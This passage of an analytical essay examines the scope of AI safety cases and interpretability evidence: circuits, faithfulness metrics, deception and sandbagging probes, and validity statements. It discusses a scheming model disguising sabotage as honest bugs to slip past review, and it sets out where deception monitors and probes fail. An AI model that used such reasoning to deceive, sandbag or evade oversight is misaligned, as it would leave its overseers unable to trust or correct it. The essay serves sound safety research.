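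Under the reviewers' method, a case is finished only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion, so the open defeaters made this one incomplete. Phuong and colleagues had called their defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. They did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. The criticism is fair when the case is used to decide on deployment. But a developer that lists no doubts can look more thorough than one that lists ten, so reviewers should also ask how hard the developer looked for doubts.

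### Whether two software failures refute the stealth premise

The reviewers' most concrete objection is to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They give two counter-examples, neither of which required exceptional stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

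Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it is not a counter-example by their own definition. The CrowdStrike outage meets the threshold, and one such case refutes the premise if the premise covers every kind of severe harm. Google DeepMind could reply that a costly outage does not significantly harm humanity, but only because it never said how much harm counts as significant.

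The outage is weaker evidence against the premise if the premise is read more narrowly, as being only about deliberate, covert harm. The CrowdStrike engineers had made a mistake and had nothing to hide. A scheming model would need some skill both to find a damaging change that passes review and to keep its colleagues from suspecting a motive.

The outage does show that one bad change can get through ordinary checks and cause enormous damage. A saboteur could try to disguise a harmful change as an honest mistake, and try again if a reviewer caught it. If one in 100 disguised faults got through, independently of the others, a model that planted 200 would have an 87% chance of getting at least one through. Reviewers might notice the pattern, but models also produce many ordinary bugs, which could hide it. Phuong and colleagues themselves noted that AI agents may have more opportunities to cause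 harm than people do, and so need less stealth.

The CrowdStrike outage therefore refutes the broad premise but not the narrow one, though it leaves less reason to set the bar at the level of the most skilled humans. It also makes the mismatch at the top of the case more serious, because the broad top claim needs the broad premise.

### Reusing the case elsewhere

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether another company could use Google DeepMind's argument. The example is RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots.

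RobotCorp could not rely on the case for three reasons. Google DeepMind had assumed its own oversight, which a customer does not receive with the model. The reviewers had assumed a threshold of $1 billion for severe harm, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. The case also still had open defeaters.

The team concluded that Google DeepMind's "inability argument" was actually a control argument, because it depended on people watching the model. A true inability claim would be far more useful to customers, since it would hold regardless of their oversight. But like Buhl and colleagues, the team expects such claims to stop working for the most capable models.

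The team then wrote a new case with clearer limits. The assured system included Gemini 2.5 with RobotCorp's own scaffold and permissions, the monitoring of its code, and protections in the robots. The supplied model itself and the internet were outside the boundary. The top claim covered three months. If RobotCorp moved to Gemini 2.6, it would have to revalidate the system before the agent could add code to its products.

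RobotCorp is fictional and the team had no evidence for the new controls, so the exercise does not show that the robots would be safe. Almost all of the 18 defeaters in the new case were still unresolved, and the team changed the decision from deploying the agent to investing in controls and collecting evidence. But with the new case, someone at RobotCorp could tell which changes would take the agent outside the scope of the claim.

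### Constrained and envelope-constrained claims

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the claims in safety cases into types. Two of these types directly state a domain of validity.

A constrained claim applies only under listed conditions. For example, it might state that a system is safe when it receives only text from internal sources and only authorised employees use it. If a contractor uses the system or someone uploads an image, the claim no longer applies, though the system may still be safe.

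Under an envelope-constrained claim, the system is safe while it stays within tested limits, and it moves to a safe state when it detects that it has left them. It might stop, offer fewer functions or hand the task to a person.

The bank could make a constrained claim that its assistant is safe enough in English. To make an envelope-constrained claim, it would add software that detects other languages and passes those customers to a member of staff. It would need evidence that the software detects other languages reliably, even when a customer switches mid-conversation, and that staff are available to take over.

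This can reduce the risk from untested inputs. In the earlier example, up to 10,000 failures a day could come from the 1% of uses that no test had covered. If a detector caught 95% of those uses and handed them over safely, at most 500 of those failures could remain. The detector would not reduce the other 3,000 possible failures, which come from the kinds of use that the tests covered.

Software can easily check some limits, such as the model version, the time since the last review or the tools an agent is using. It is very hard to detect whether a model has begun to recognise its tests, or whether a new attack differs from those that testers tried. A developer can still list such limits, but someone has to look for signs that the system has crossed them. The word "envelope" does not specify any limits by itself, and the GSN standard includes it among words that are essentially meaningless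 unless they are defined in verifiable terms.

Google DeepMind could have constrained its top claim, for example by stating that a named version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, used by specified teams with specified tools and oversight, could not cause more than $1 billion of damage by scheming within four months. The evidence might still have been too weak, but the reviewers would not have had to guess what it was meant to support.

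Conditional claims backed by test results were the most common kind in the studies Lee and colleagues reviewed. But at most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring and governance after deployment, so most state some limits without providing a way to notice when a system exceeds them. Many also claim that a system is no worse than another without establishing that the other is safe.

### Criticism from safety engineering

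AI researchers borrowed safety cases from safety engineering, where some specialists would want more than a clearly stated scope. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for frontier AI have lost much of the original method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired, whereas AI researchers mostly write about the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because they didn't crash in tests.

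Feakins and colleagues also find the analysis of hazards too narrow. Safety engineers first describe the system and its setting, then work out what could go wrong and how to reduce the risk. Writers on AI often start from a few catastrophes, which some define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level. A safety case limited to catastrophes may be useful, but any claim that the model is "safe" should state that limit.

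Another complaint is that authors attach evidence to a claim without explaining how it supports the claim. In one published template, evidence directly supports a claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Reviewers found the same fault in Google DeepMind's case. GSN allows evidence to support a claim directly, but the lowest claims are supposed to describe what the evidence shows, such as "The model failed these 40 tasks." "No risk" goes much further, and explaining how the evidence supports it would have required discussing elicitation, the choice of tasks and the setting.

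Feakins and colleagues warn that without this work, a safety case can turn into "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision someone has already made.

Lee and colleagues are less confident that the older methods will transfer. Traditional cases rely on detailed specifications and predictable parts, while AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. No developer can calculate from a training plan how often a model will deceive its users, the way an engineer can calculate from a wing's design how much load it will bear. Feakins and colleagues accept that some methods, such as mathematical proofs about software, may not work for large general-purpose models. Records of careful development are still useful, for example to show which tests resembled the training data. But safety cases for AI will probably have to rely more on tests of the finished model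 than those in aviation do, so the limits of those tests matter more.

Feakins and colleagues include their own example of a safety case, with controls during development, at release and afterwards. It covers the life of a model better than Google DeepMind's case does. However, its top claim, that a "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact", does not specify the version, setting or period it applies to.

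## How far interpretability findings reach

Buhl and colleagues expected safety cases to need evidence from inside the model. Interpretability researchers gather this evidence by studying a model's activations and how its parts affect each other. Their findings also have a domain of validity, because each comes from particular prompts, a particular model and a particular way of scoring the result.

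A circuit is a set of a model's parts that together carry out a task. A probe reads a single property from the activations, such as whether an answer is deceptive or whether the model recognizes that it is being evaluated. A feature dictionary is a long list of patterns, called features, that a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, learns from the activations. This network rebuilds each activation by adding a few features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

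| Finding | Typical basis | Usual measure | Broader sentence readers take from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Sentences built from a few templates, in one small model | Share of the model's performance that the circuit reproduces | "The model uses this algorithm for the task" |
| Probe | Labelled answers in one format, at one layer of one model | How well the probe separates honest from deceptive answers | "The probe detects lies" |
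| Feature dictionary | A large sample of text, at one layer of one model | How closely the features rebuild the activations, and how easily people can label them | "These are the concepts the model uses" |

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-studied circuit in a language model comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) examined how the model finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Its test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

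Wang and colleagues' explanation concerns attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in a text. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice in the sentence, others suppress the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues describe it as 1.1% of the total because they count each head separately at every position in the sentence.

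Researchers tested the circuit by replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This removes information about which name repeats but keeps the grammar. They then measured the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the two names. It was 3.56 for the full model and 0.46 lower for the circuit alone, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Researchers call this share the circuit's faithfulness.

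Completeness was a harder test. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should reduce performance by the same amount. The reductions were roughly equal when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole group at once. But when they searched for the set of heads that made the two results differ most, the gap was up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. When they disabled the main heads that copy the name, other heads took over copying it, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

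The experiments also left the model's other main components, the MLP layers, in place. The model cannot do the task if every MLP layer after the first is disabled. The evidence therefore supports the claim that these 26 heads, with the MLP layers intact, reproduce 87% of the logit difference on these templates, but not the claim that they are the parts GPT-2 uses to find an indirect object. Wang and colleagues also say that the circuit fails the most challenging tests.

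### Changed prompts and interpretability illusions

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added a short sentence to the prompts saying that Mary was happy. Now both names appear twice, so an algorithm that removes every repeated name has nothing left to output. The full model still preferred the right name about 89% of the time. The circuit, which should have failed, did better than the model:

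| Prompt | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| One extra mention of the recipient | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Two extra mentions | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit's high scores came from the test procedure, so they don't show that the explanation generalizes well. Disabling everything outside the circuit left only the path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, so those heads could suppress only the wrong name. In the full model, the same heads also respond to the repeated "Mary" and do worse. The original prompts could not have shown this, because only one name repeats in them.

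Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the changed prompts. The new circuits contained all the same heads, and 92% and 85% of the connections overlapped with those of the original circuit. They conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That is fair if it refers to which parts the model uses, but the three-step algorithm does not generalize, because it predicts a failure that the model mostly avoids.

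An interpretability illusion is an explanation that fits one dataset but fails on another. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the term in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an older language model. The sentences that most activated a given neuron seemed to share a simple theme, but the theme changed when the researchers used a different dataset. Anyone who checked only one dataset would have confidently given the neuron a misleading label.

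Circuits can change with the template as well. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, took 1,000 prompts that test whether a verb agrees with its subject and found a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups, and a circuit averaged over all the templates would hide this split. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because nobody can list every way of phrasing the task.

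This seems to contradict the large overlap that Nainani and colleagues found, possibly because the two studies changed different things. Nainani and colleagues added a sentence to the same kind of prompt and compared circuits for whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared individual prompts across templates. A circuit may stay the same under one kind of change but not another, so anyone who claims that a circuit "generalizes" should say which change was tested. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) formally defines one version of this property, the consistency of a model's circuit across the subtasks of a task.

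Wu and colleagues' conclusion goes beyond their evidence in places. They suggest that large language models may be "inherently hard to steer", but they compared templates on three simple tasks using GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which each have fewer than 200 million parameters.

### Other ways of scoring the same circuit

The 87% figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues disabled the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in other ways. The original test disabled whole heads. When they disabled individual connections instead, the scores rose substantially, and the median was well over 100% with the positions that the circuit specifies. Scores fell when they replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, and when they disabled heads at every position in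 the text. All of these are reasonable choices, and some would have made the circuit look much less convincing.

A circuit's faithfulness score even depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores for the indirect-object circuit.

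Scores for single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu and colleagues consider the most extreme scores largely harmless, because they tend to occur where the model's own effect is small, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. This happens with the second prompt in the example. This explains the outliers, but a safety claim about rare inputs would still need the spread of scores as well as the average.

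Researchers also have to decide how faithful a circuit must be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one on the indirect-object task. To reach 85% faithfulness, both models needed about 1,000 connections. To reach 95%, the ordinary model needed 16,000 and the adversarially trained one 2,000. At 70%, the ordinary model needed only 512 and the adversarially trained one 1,000, though the study does not count a subgraph that unfaithful as a circuit. A claim that "only 1,000 connections matter" therefore means little without the faithfulness threshold.

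Better measurement may not reveal a single correct circuit, because which circuit is correct can depend on how the task is defined. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny models compiled from known programs, where the right answer is available. One connection carried only information about each word's position. It appears necessary if the researcher sets its activations to zero, but unnecessary if the researcher swaps in activations from another input, because the positions are the same in both inputs. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task.

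### Deception probes on unfamiliar data

A probe that detected any kind of deception would be very useful for safety claims, because it could catch a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

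In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple examples, such as answers to instructions to lie or be honest. They tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in more realistic settings, including one where the model hid insider trading and one where it underperformed on purpose. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, but the researchers still judged the performance too weak for a robust defence against deception.

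*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) used four of the same datasets with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its probe, trained only on role-play scenarios, had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging, which is not much better than guessing. The two studies differ in several ways besides model size, so they do not show that probes work better on large models. But the high scores from 2025 do not apply to every probe trained on simple lies.

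If the probe's scores for honest and deceptive answers follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.606 means that a threshold flagging 1% of honest answers would catch only about 3% of the sandbagging. At 0.874, the same threshold rule would catch about 24% of the deceptive answers. Because most uses of a model are honest, lowering the threshold to catch more would create more false alarms than staff could handle.

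The model contained the information the probe needed. Yoo and Skapars reduced the activations to the 100 directions along which the role-play data varied most. Probes trained on the unfamiliar datasets, using only these directions, scored between 0.869 and 0.950. But the role-play probe had put most of its weight on directions that seemed to reflect surface features of the role-plays.

A probe trained on role-play did better when labelled examples from the new dataset guided the choice of directions, scoring 0.929 on the harder insider-trading test and 0.832 on sandbagging. A developer worried about an unforeseen kind of deception would not have such examples, so Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each direction and judge whether it would generalise. This raised the insider-trading score from 0.706 to 0.881 but the sandbagging score only from 0.606 to 0.662. The result is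 for one layer of one model, and developers who claim a model lacks an ability most need the method to work on sandbagging.

A probe can also appear to transfer because the new test shares an irrelevant cue with the training data. In *Rift* (2026), a probe on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on lies about 12 geography facts and then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects had the same format, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned to recognise that format. Testing the probe on a different kind of lie would help show whether it did. For now, the result supports a claim about new subjects in the same format.

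### The shortage of reliable examples

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda raise a more basic objection in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). To evaluate a detector, researchers need answers they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that such examples are lacking. A false statement may simply be a mistake. Deception also requires something like an intention to mislead, which is hard to establish from the text. For example, a model that plays a liar at the user's request says false things without deceiving that user.

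The labels in Yoo and Skapars' experiment show why it is hard to judge how far a probe's results reach. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded each answer as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and Yoo and Skapars removed the ambiguous ones. This is a sensible way to get clean data, but a deployed monitor has to handle ambiguous answers too. Also, if GPT-4o mistakes a convincing performance for deception, a probe that makes the same mistake scores higher than one that classifies the answer correctly.

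Probes may still be useful before anyone solves this problem. A developer could use a probe to choose which conversations staff should read, and judge the probe by how many real problems the staff find. A claim that no alarm means no deception is much harder to support, because it requires knowing how often the probe misses kinds of deception that researchers have not yet seen.

### Feature dictionaries and simpler methods

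Detectors built from dictionary features can generalize worse than ordinary linear probes. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionary features would help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data, since a feature for "harmful request" might ignore the accidental details that mislead an ordinary probe. An ordinary linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even in unfamiliar prompts. A probe restricted to about 20 dictionary features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

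In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues made a broader comparison under four difficult conditions: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test inputs that differed from the training inputs. Probes built on sparse autoencoders beat standard methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods did not consistently improve the results.

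These comparisons are evidence against using dictionaries to build more robust detectors. Readable descriptions can still be useful. They helped Yoo and Skapars choose directions that transferred, although those directions came from a simpler method. Anthropic's interpretability team still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool in its *Circuits Updates* (2026). Even if a dictionary misses a great deal, researchers can use its features to form hypotheses about a model and test them in other ways.

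How much a dictionary misses depends on the measure. Researchers often insert the rebuilt activations into the model and measure how much worse it predicts the next word. If its prediction error rises from 3.0 to 3.2, compared with 10 when the activations are deleted entirely, the dictionary has "recovered" 97% of the loss. But small increases in error can represent a large loss of ability. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time usually made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power.

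Bushnaq's estimate is from 2024 and relies on extrapolated trends. In a reply, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, agreed with the general point but noted that converting to computing power is difficult. He added that researchers did not know how to evaluate the quality of dictionaries. A claim that a dictionary "explains" a layer should give the actual increase in error, because a percentage is measured against a baseline that is very easy to beat.

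### Larger models

Most detailed circuits come from models far smaller than those in use. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, and again found a small set of heads that directly affected the output. Not all of them attended to the two names, which suggested more complex behaviour than in the smaller model. The original description may therefore not hold even after this modest increase in size.

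Interpretability methods can generalize better than the findings they produce. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, picks the letter of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. Standard techniques still identified a small set of important components. The researchers could partly explain some of the attention heads as tracking an answer's place in the list, but the explanation was less complete when they replaced the usual letters with random labels.

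Some newer methods avoid having to transfer findings between models by training again for each one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe its activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. They report that the descriptions became more informative during training in Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which is evidence that the method works across these sizes and generations. Each description still applies only to the model it came from.

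### Reporting how often a method works

Interpretability papers usually present the cases that worked. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku on individual prompts, including one where it planned a rhyme before writing the line. They reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

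Readers can use a success rate like this to estimate how likely the method is to work on a prompt of their own. A description of the prompts tested would make the rate even more useful, because the prompts researchers think to try may be easier to explain than those that matter for safety.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' training method directly rewards a description only for allowing the second copy to rebuild the activations, not for being true to the model's computation, so a fluent description could be wrong. In their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model seemed to believe it was in a test without saying so. As a precaution, they checked their case studies with independent methods, such as changing the prompt.

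These limits tend to disappear in summaries. On its research page, Anthropic describes the study as training Claude "to translate its thoughts into human-readable text", which might lead a reader to take a description as a transcript. The paper calls the descriptions "plausible interpretations of model internals". In *Circuits Updates*, by contrast, the same team asks readers to treat its findings like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting, which makes them hard to cite as settled evidence for a safety claim.

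### Compact proofs

The strictest way to state how far an explanation reaches is to turn it into a mathematical guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which researchers specify a set of inputs with their frequencies, then write a program that uses the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the model on those inputs. This bound is certain, whereas the bound from a clean test holds only at a given confidence level. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the proof is still valid but the guaranteed accuracy is lower, so the quality of the guarantee is also a measure of the explanation.

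Gross and colleagues introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small models trained to output the largest number in a list. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible list. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, that takes 64^4, or about 16.8 million, runs. If the model works by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it, a proof can use this to check about 262,000 combinations of three numbers instead of every list. Shortcuts that leave out more detail reduce the computation further but usually weaken the guarantee.

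Testing a language model on every input is infeasible. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^70 possible prompts of only 15 tokens. A proof would need an explanation that covers nearly all of them at once.

The main obstacle to a proof is the part of the model that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that small errors with no recognisable structure add up through the calculation, and a proof has to assume that they all go in the worst direction. With 100 independent errors of size 0.01, the worst-case total is 1, while a typical total is about 0.1 because most of the errors cancel out. Gross and colleagues suggest arguing about the typical case instead, which would be more practical for larger models but would give up the certainty of a proof.

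"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" uses an understanding of a model's internals to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, but demonstrates the method only on models with one attention layer and no MLP layers, which are far simpler than GPT-2 small. A program must also be able to check the property being proved. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to define, but nobody has a comparable definition of "does not deceive the user". And because the guarantee covers average accuracy, a model with a proven accuracy of 99.9% could still fail on one input in a thousand, and an attacker could look for those inputs.

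### The turn to narrower questions

The largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, emphasises proxy tasks with testable results. These tasks make it easier to tell whether a method helps, but success on a proxy supports a claim about the real problem only if the two are similar enough.

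A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but it now prioritizes work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to its thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

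Lindsey's priorities include investigating past misbehaviour and monitoring models for new misbehaviour, which need very different domains of validity. In an investigation, researchers want to know what a particular model was responding to when it took a particular action. They can study the transcript in detail, change the prompt and see whether the explanation holds. A monitor has to work on inputs that nobody has seen, possibly for a model that has been trained further. A probe that helped explain one incident would need tests on other incidents, and on a large amount of ordinary use, before a developer could rely on it to flag new misbehaviour.

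## What an explicit statement of validity would contain

Some fields already publish the conditions under which a product is meant to work or a finding is meant to hold. They differ in which conditions they list and in what happens when someone goes outside those conditions.

### Limits in driving, medicine and psychology

The operational design domain of an automated car lists the conditions in which it is designed to drive itself, such as the area, the weather and the time of day. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides such a list into parameters with their ranges, such as the car's speed, and relationships between parameters, such as the tightest turn the car can make at each speed. The relationships matter because a car may cope with heavy rain or motorway speeds but not both at once. Monitoring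 software can check whether the car is still inside its domain. If it isn't, the system can hand over to a person or bring the car to a safe stop.

The idea has spread to aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies it to any AI-based system. But the lists are often incomplete. Experts can easily give a range of altitudes for an aircraft, but Christensen and colleagues consider some relationships between conditions almost impossible to define in advance, for example when they depend on the weather. A vehicle can therefore be inside its written domain and still meet a combination of conditions that nobody considered.

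A drug's label lists its approved uses, doses, known side effects and the patients who should not take it. In the United States, doctors may still prescribe the drug for other purposes, which is called off-label use, but the manufacturer generally may not promote it for them. Off-label prescribing helps patients whom drug trials often leave out, such as children, but the evidence behind it can be thin, and some companies have encouraged it for profit. In 2004, Warner-Lambert agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $430 million over its promotion of Neurontin, an epilepsy drug, for unapproved uses. Restricting the seller more than the user would be sensible for AI models too, because a developer can't control every use of its model but does control its own advertising.

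In psychology, *Constraints on Generality (COG)* (Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, 2017) proposed that every paper state which people, materials, procedures and historical circumstances its findings should hold for, and why. In one of its examples, bridge players overestimated how well they would do in each session but accurately remembered their past results. The statement for that study predicts the same pattern in other games among regular opponents, but possibly only in games that mix skill and luck. In another example, an experiment led students to "remember" a childhood prank that never happened. Its statement includes a warning against using the experiment's rate of false memories to estimate how often people falsely remember sexual abuse.

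These statements determine what counts as a fair test of a finding. If authors claim that a result holds for all adults, a study of any sample of adults can count against it. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) argues that researchers often cannot settle afterwards whether a new study was close enough to the original. A blog post, *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, complains that authors "suddenly remember" their conditions when someone fails to repeat their result.

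Psychologists have only partly adopted the proposal. In its *Manuscript Structure, Style, and Content Guidelines*, the Association for Psychological Science asks authors to discuss constraints on generality along with other limitations. Seven years after the proposal, Clarke, Alley and colleagues (2024), in *Looking our limitations in the eye*, were still calling for more thorough and honest reporting of limitations.

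### Describing an open-ended set of uses

An automated car has one job, while the same general-purpose model may write poems, review contracts and manage a company's servers. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that assessors should not begin by trying to evaluate such a model for every conceivable task. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no standard assessment for vehicles in general. Khlaaf similarly proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model, with an operational design domain in five categories:

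- the application, such as health or law
- the people involved, from users to the workers who label training data
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as race, age and disability
- assets, such as money, data and computing power

Assessors work through combinations of these categories and record what could go wrong. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a classifier misses a skin cancer on a patient who is not white because its training data did not properly represent such patients. The assessors rate the severity and probability of each hazard, add safeguards, and repeat the process until they remove the unacceptable risks.

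Khlaaf gives 17 example applications and 19 protected characteristics. These already make 323 pairs, so the work is manageable only if assessors start from one application. The categories describe the deployment context in detail, but none covers elicitation effort or expiry conditions. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the probability of a hazard.

Nobody can list every input, even for a single application. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, accepts that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system. Navaie compares this to clinical trials, which cannot cover every kind of patient but still make claims about treatments more reliable and easier to challenge. A validity statement can handle this by treating every use it does not describe as outside the domain.

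Christensen and colleagues define the domain from recorded conditions that belong to it, instead of writing the list by hand. Their method scores how close a new condition is to each recorded one, from 0 to 1. If the scores are *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the combined score is 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…, so scores of 0.5 and 0.4 combine to 0.7. The new condition is inside the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold. Designers set the threshold using held-out examples and a stated limit on how often the method may wrongly exclude a valid condition. If a condition known to be outside the domain scores too high, the method narrows the range over which nearby recorded conditions raise the score.

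A domain of validity is much harder to state for language than for numbers such as speed and altitude, because "delete the old backups" and "don't delete the old backups" are close in wording but opposite in meaning. A statement of validity for a language model therefore has to rely mostly on features that software or staff can check, such as the type of task, the tools and the length of a run.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot inspect

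The claim inventory that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would accompany papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each safety claim, authors would list the materials needed to evaluate it and describe its scope in four parts:

- the system tested, including which checkpoint
- the test environment, such as an offline test or live use
- the components present, such as elicitation, scoring, monitoring and human review
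- the uncertainties, such as grader errors and evaluation awareness

The scope has no entry for expiry conditions. Authors would also assign each claim to a disclosure tier, which limits how much the claim can support:

| Tier | Who can inspect the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with enough detail to rerun the test | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
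| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, and no conclusion that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

The restricted tier is the most contentious. A developer that has seen the evidence may reasonably act on it, since secrecy does not make a result less accurate. But outsiders can't tell whether a secret test was done carefully, so its result gives them much less reason to believe the claim.

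Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the tiers with an invented paper. Its main claim, based on 2,400 prompts, is that a model called Frontier-7B stays below a threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A confidential panel finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope but adds three caveats. The grading model disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, the testers did not use an agent scaffold, and nobody tested the effect of evaluation awareness. If that rate of disagreement held for all 2,400 prompts, about 192 grades would be in doubt. The paper also includes a report of 90 days of monitoring without an escalation, but this is in the restricted tier and counts only as background.

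The invented paper's title still says that the training reduces the risk "Below Critical Capability Threshold", although the panel's finding does not cover agents. Many readers see only the title or abstract, so the rules on scope should apply to those too. Developers make many of their most important claims in system cards, which NeurIPS does not review, but they could voluntarily use the same format there.

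Developers can keep some details secret from attackers and competitors and still publish most of a validity statement. For example, attackers learn little from knowing that testers used one checkpoint and no scaffold. Navaie points out that drug companies keep manufacturing routes secret but publish trial protocols and side-effect data.

Navaie suggests that developers redact material too sensitive to publish in full, share it with vetted outsiders or delay its release. A public record would state what kinds of material the developer had withheld, who approved the decision and when they would reconsider it. Attackers could still use a published list of a model's weak points to decide where to look. But they can also find weak points by testing the model themselves, while most customers depend on what the developer tells them.

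### Avoiding boilerplate

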